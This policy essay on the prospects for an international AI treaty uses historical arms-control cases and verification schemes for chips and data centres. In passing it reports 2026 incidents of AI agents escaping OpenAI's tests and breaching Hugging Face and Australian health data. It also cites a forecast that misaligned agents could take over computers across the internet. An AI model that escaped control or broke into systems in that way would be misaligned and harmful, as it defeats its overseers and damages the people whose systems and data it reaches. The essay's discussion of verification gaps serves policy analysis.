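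A shortage of facts does not easily explain this failure. Diplomats have argued for years over how to define an autonomous weapon and how much human control is enough, and engineers could help with both questions. But governments can know without a scientific panel that a machine can pick a target and might be useful in a war. Every delegation has had twelve years of talks in which to understand the subject, and the states most interested in these weapons are still unwilling to be bound.

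### Disagreement about facts or about interests

In their main statements and votes of 2026, governments did very little to dispute the science, whether by denying that agents had escaped from OpenAI's tests or by asking for better evidence before agreeing to anything. This suggests that the science was not their main disagreement. The United States objected to the UN's authority, China to American dominance, and the Group of 77 to its members' lack of resources, while most opponents of the Russian draft objected to Russia's timing. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that views of AI's risks were converging across international meetings, partly because the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report had listed similar risks.

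The stated positions also fit each party's interests closely. The United States, which has most of the computing power, wants no global rules, and China, its main rival, wants a forum where the United States can be outvoted. Countries without AI industries ask for help building them, and the EU, which has already regulated its own market, would like others to be held to similar standards. These interests would remain even if a new scientific report removed every doubt about what today's models can do.

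Official statements are a poor guide to what governments believe, however, and could hide a factual disagreement. In the earlier example of two states in a race, a state might refuse to hold back because it put the chance of disaster at only 5 percent, or because it put the chance at 30 percent but stood to gain 40 from winning. It would give the same speech at the UN in either case. When President Trump says that AI should stay exactly where it is, nobody outside the White House can tell which of these reasons is closer to his own.

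The United States has accepted an incident channel with China and asked its own companies for early access to their best models, so it probably does not think the danger is negligible. But it has refused anything that might slow its companies down. A government would behave this way if it saw a real but modest risk and a very large potential benefit. More certainty about the risk could change its decision only if the risk turned out to be much higher than it now assumes, and the UN panel has said nobody can reliably estimate how high the risk is.

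The public record mostly shows conflicting interests and a dispute over which institution should have authority. Only one factual question, how likely a catastrophe is, could still change a major power's position, and governments have hardly discussed it in public. The answer would make less difference to most other countries, because they have already said they want international cooperation and are waiting to see who will pay for it and whom it will bind.

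## What would make governments willing to negotiate

Governments negotiate when they expect to be better off with a treaty than without one. That depends on more than the science, since rivals might cheat and voters might object. Past treaties suggest five conditions that make talks more likely. As of December 2026, none is fully met for AI, though some are closer to being met than they were a year earlier.

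### The leading powers must expect to lose from a race

The United States and China would both have to believe that unrestrained development was worse for them than a limit on both countries. In the example of two states in a race, this happened once the expected loss from a disaster exceeded the gain from racing alone.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026) argued that neither country saw it this way. Each hopes that very advanced AI will bring an advantage its rival cannot match, and fears that the other will gain that advantage first. A government will keep racing if it fears losing the race more than it fears the technology.

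In 2025, an interviewer asked the American vice president, JD Vance, about pausing dangerous AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes his reply that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He doubted that the other side would hold back, which is the problem in an assurance game, but he didn't deny the danger.

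Since then the signals have been mixed. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But the American government is acting more cautiously than Trump talks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also think a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

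The American and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. They had held no official talks on it since 2024, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). American officials wanted a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate, but before Xi's visit AI was discussed in a meeting that also covered trade. At the summit, the leaders set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Exchanging views commits neither side to anything, but the article reports that the next exchange is due in November.

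Faster AI progress could make both governments more willing to negotiate or less. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's growing ability to build its own successors is a reason to slow down, because it could outpace people's ability to control the results. A government could also see the same evidence as a reason to hurry, since a small lead might soon become decisive.

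### What followed the Cuban crisis and Chernobyl

Leaders sometimes change their minds only after a fright. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Written messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the two leaders sometimes resorted to public radio broadcasts. The following June their governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a partial nuclear test ban treaty with Britain.

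Both leaders agreed to the test ban after they had seen how quickly they could lose control of events. No scientific discovery explains the timing, since experts still disagreed about underground explosions.

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires states to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross borders. The other sets out how states can ask for and provide help.

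The agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, in 1984 and 1985, which the drafters could work from. They finished in mid-August, before Soviet scientists explained the causes of the accident to foreign experts later that month. Governments could agree that neighbours should be told about such an accident without first agreeing on why the reactor had exploded. A treaty on the safety of reactors themselves took until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

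Wilkinson and colleagues think four things decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules: whether people see it as a shared threat, whether someone's authority to respond is accepted, whether there are already institutions to act through, and whether the main players' interests align. They credit part of the success after Chernobyl to the existing agency. But two later disasters in the table show that existing institutions are not enough.

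| Shock | What governments agreed | Time taken | Groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline, then a partial test ban | About 8 and 9 months | Test ban talks since 1958 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Agency guidelines |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Non-binding declaration on reactor safety | Almost 4 years | Nuclear safety convention |
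| COVID-19, 2020 | World Health Organization pandemic agreement | Over 5 years | International health regulations |
| AI incidents, disclosed from July 2026 | US-China channel for AI incidents | 10 weeks | Little |

Agreements reached quickly after a shock have mostly required little of governments. In 1986, after Chernobyl, governments promised only to notify each other of nuclear accidents. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but other governments, including the United States, would not accept it because of how it could affect existing plants.

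### Why the AI incidents of 2026 have produced less

Governments responded to this summer's incidents faster than they did to the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, whereas Washington and Moscow took eight months after the crisis to agree on the nuclear hotline. But governments have not agreed to any counterpart to the 1963 test ban, which limited what each side could do.

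One reason is that the incidents hurt nobody. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face breach was easy to dismiss because the economic damage was minimal, and easy to blame on a single company. He thought both reactions were mistaken, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He knows the technology well and may be right, but a forecast doesn't frighten people as much as radioactive rain does.

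Evidence of the breach of the Australian government's health data was also easier to hide than evidence of the Chernobyl accident. Any country downwind of Chernobyl could measure the fallout, while Australia's government took months to learn of the breach. And AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, where governments already met and had draft rules ready.

States could probably agree on a treaty modelled on the 1986 convention on nuclear accident notification, adopted after Chernobyl. Each state would have to tell the others promptly if an AI system developed or run on its territory broke into computers abroad. The treaty would not restrict any AI models. The 1986 convention left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and an AI treaty could do the same for incidents involving military systems. States would first need to require their companies to report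 such incidents to them.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements, including their red lines, before a crisis, because the political opening that follows one closes as attention moves on. They say that a crisis is not desirable. Relying on one would be a poor plan, because an accident serious enough to force limits might be too serious to recover from.

### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

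Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that rivals can make an agreement without trusting each other if each has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Inspectors could provide that confidence, but they might also learn how a company's models work. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numerical values that training produces. American companies would be similarly reluctant.

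*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the checks in eight proposed agreements and divides the checking into three jobs: tracking new chips, watching known data centres and finding hidden ones. It covers only whether the checks are technically possible, not whether companies or governments would allow them.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines from ASML. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If a factory refused inspection, the parties could try to halt its production by cutting off its supply of equipment.

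Inspectors also need to know that a chip has stayed where its owner says it is. Site visits are a well-established way to check, but they are intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a newer, less intrusive method, which is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The paper suggests trying such methods on American export controls first, which would give governments practice before a treaty depended on them. Enforcement of those controls is already a concern in Congress, where members questioned Nvidia's chief executive in early December about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through another company.

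Watching a known data centre is harder, because inspectors must learn what the chips are doing without seeing private data. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a system for this:

1. Devices on every cable into and out of the data centre compute a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint, since any change to the data almost certainly changes the code.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator can watch that line and confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
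3. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data match without showing them to the inspectors.
4. The facility reruns the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded result.

The inspectors would not have to check many records. If the operator had falsified one record in every thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance that they all miss is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4 percent. The same number of checks is enough however much data the centre handles.

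So far this is only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Other parts of the system need more work. Rerunning an AI computation does not always give exactly the same output, which leaves some room for cheating. Someone must also guard the building against hidden cables and transmitters. Even then, an operator could run a forbidden job, but would find it hard to get the results out unnoticed.

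### The problem of hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing power. The research group Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

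Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, a hidden cluster of that size would need little more than a day to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ and more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Real training runs are slower, but a low limit would still be hard to enforce, while inspectors would have a good chance of enforcing one that applied only to the very largest runs.

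Algorithms improve every year, so a treaty becomes harder to check the longer governments delay negotiating. Stopping new chips from reaching secret sites would help, because inspectors would then have to find only the chips that a country had hidden before it joined.

Research is harder still to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on declared chips cannot rule out progress in a secret data centre. A country could develop a banned method there and then use it in a large training run at a monitored site. Inspectors might notice the new method if they reviewed the training, but they would have to look closely at what companies most want to protect.

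For now, rivals could agree to register new chips and monitor the largest data centres, and check much of this with inspectors and cameras that already exist. They could not yet verify a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose. No government has yet given AI researchers a job like the one seismologists had in preparing the nuclear test ban.

### Support in the United States

An American president normally needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, which means support from both parties. Voters seem open to restraint. In a poll by the news site Transformer, reported by Hashim and colleagues, they said they want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but voters didn't have to give anything up to say so, and they might feel differently if a slowdown seemed to help China or hurt their pensions.

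Organised pressure is also growing. In September a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

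Congress has been slow to respond. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, members had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
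- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the doubling times the UN panel reported, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete would grow 6- to 23-fold in that time.

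None of these bills requires a treaty, but any of them would help bring one about. A government that can inspect and stop its own companies can promise other governments that it will. American companies facing strict rules at home would also have a reason to want the same rules for Chinese companies, much as DuPont preferred a treaty to American limits alone. But opponents can argue that Congress should not bind American companies until China agrees to bind its own.

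Public opinion plays a different part in China, where the leadership doesn't need to win an election or a contested vote to ratify a treaty. That makes it easier for the leadership to decide to join, and also to reverse that decision.

### Company leaders who want to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. Altman has also said that a deal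 between the United States and China could fit on one page.

Karpf does not think the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hashim (2026) also criticizes the company in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, which describes a leaked draft law that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed stronger principles, including compulsory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

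Whatever their motives, the companies have made it harder for politicians to object to a treaty on the grounds that everyone who builds AI regards limits as unworkable. The companies also need government support for their own plan because, as Amodei admits, some forms of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without it.

Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Amodei's plan would keep China permanently behind the United States. He wrote that pacing would provide time without sacrificing the American lead, and he wants to keep US export controls on chips while the two countries discuss safety. He also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese officials would probably want some relief from the export controls in exchange for accepting limits, and few people in Washington are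 offering it.

### What other countries would want in return

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, they received a right to civilian nuclear technology, a promise of help in using it, and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Nearly every country eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the bargain was attractive enough. But the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and many other members complain that only they have kept their promises. Drafters of an AI treaty could therefore specify the benefits as precisely as the duties, with amounts and dates.

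Under an AI treaty, a country without advanced AI would give up less than a country that abandoned a nuclear weapons programme. It would mainly lose the freedom to host unregulated data centres, to build frontier models later, and perhaps to use some open models. In return, it might ask for affordable computing power, training for its own experts, prompt warning of incidents, and compensation for damage caused by foreign AI systems.

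Sharing AI may also be safer than sharing nuclear technology was. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. With AI, a company can let people use a model over the internet without handing over the model itself. But the company or its government can cut off access, so poorer countries would want a treaty to guarantee it.

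The offers so far are modest. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building countries' skills at the Geneva meeting in July. Guterres steps down at the end of December, so his successor will have to secure the funding for them. Neither offer requires a country to accept any limits, so both are aid rather than part of a bargain.

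### A small group first, or everyone from the start

The partial test ban shows that a small group can negotiate a treaty quickly but cannot bind a rising power that it leaves out. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in Moscow in less than two weeks. More than a hundred other countries soon signed it, but France and China refused. China, which was about to become a nuclear power, regarded the treaty as a way to protect the existing nuclear powers, and it tested its first bomb the following year.

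To be useful, an AI treaty would need at least the United States, China and the places that make advanced chips. Taiwan is one of those places, but China would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency has dealt with a similar problem for decades by inspecting nuclear sites in Taiwan under an arrangement that involves the United States.

A universal negotiation would give every country a say in rules that affect it and make it harder for companies to move to a place without rules. But the Center on International Cooperation observes that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. The American government's objection to UN authority over AI adds to the difficulty.

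Governments can negotiate different parts of an agreement in different groups. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other countries then strengthened the articles on civilian technology and disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968. For AI, a small group could likewise negotiate limits on training and the inspections to enforce them, while all states worked out how to notify each other of incidents and share benefits. This seems the most practical course, because only a few countries need to accept the limits at first, while nearly all need to take part in notification.

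The UN panel would add more to a universal negotiation than to a small group of governments, which would need its own tests. The panel could still help other governments decide whether to join the group later by telling them whether the published evidence supported its limits. In a universal negotiation, the panel's findings on cross-border harm would give the General Assembly a reason to open talks, and delegations without experts could start from the panel's reports instead of an American or Chinese briefing.

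### Whether political will has to come first

A sceptic could say that leaders first decide to negotiate for political reasons and then look for science to justify the decision. Wilkinson and colleagues come close to this view when they blame the failure of AI governance on the political economy of AI rather than a lack of foresight. History gives the view some support. The Chernobyl conventions were ready before the scientific review, and in 1963 governments worked around an unresolved scientific dispute as soon as they wanted a treaty.

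But scientific findings can influence what leaders want. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected children's milk teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them, a radioactive product of nuclear tests. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that the amount had risen as testing continued. Even parents with no opinion about seismology understood that fallout was in their children's bones. Nobody can say how much this contributed to the test ban, but it helped turn a distant military question into a domestic one. News of dying forests had a similar effect in West Germany before the country changed its policy on acid rain.

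Evidence has begun to have this effect with AI too, though little of it has come from the UN. The coalition that wrote to the Senate cited incidents and whistleblowers but not the UN panel. Amodei relied on his company's experience and on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The US government rejects the panel, so the panel's findings will probably reach American voters only if American scientists and legislators repeat them.

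The milk-teeth findings also suggest what kind of evidence could build support. They concerned harm that had already reached ordinary families, and other laboratories could repeat the measurements. A yearly count of the hospitals, banks and public services that AI agents had broken into in each country would have both qualities, while a panel's estimate of the chance of human extinction would have neither. Governments could start collecting the figures for this count before they agreed on anything else.
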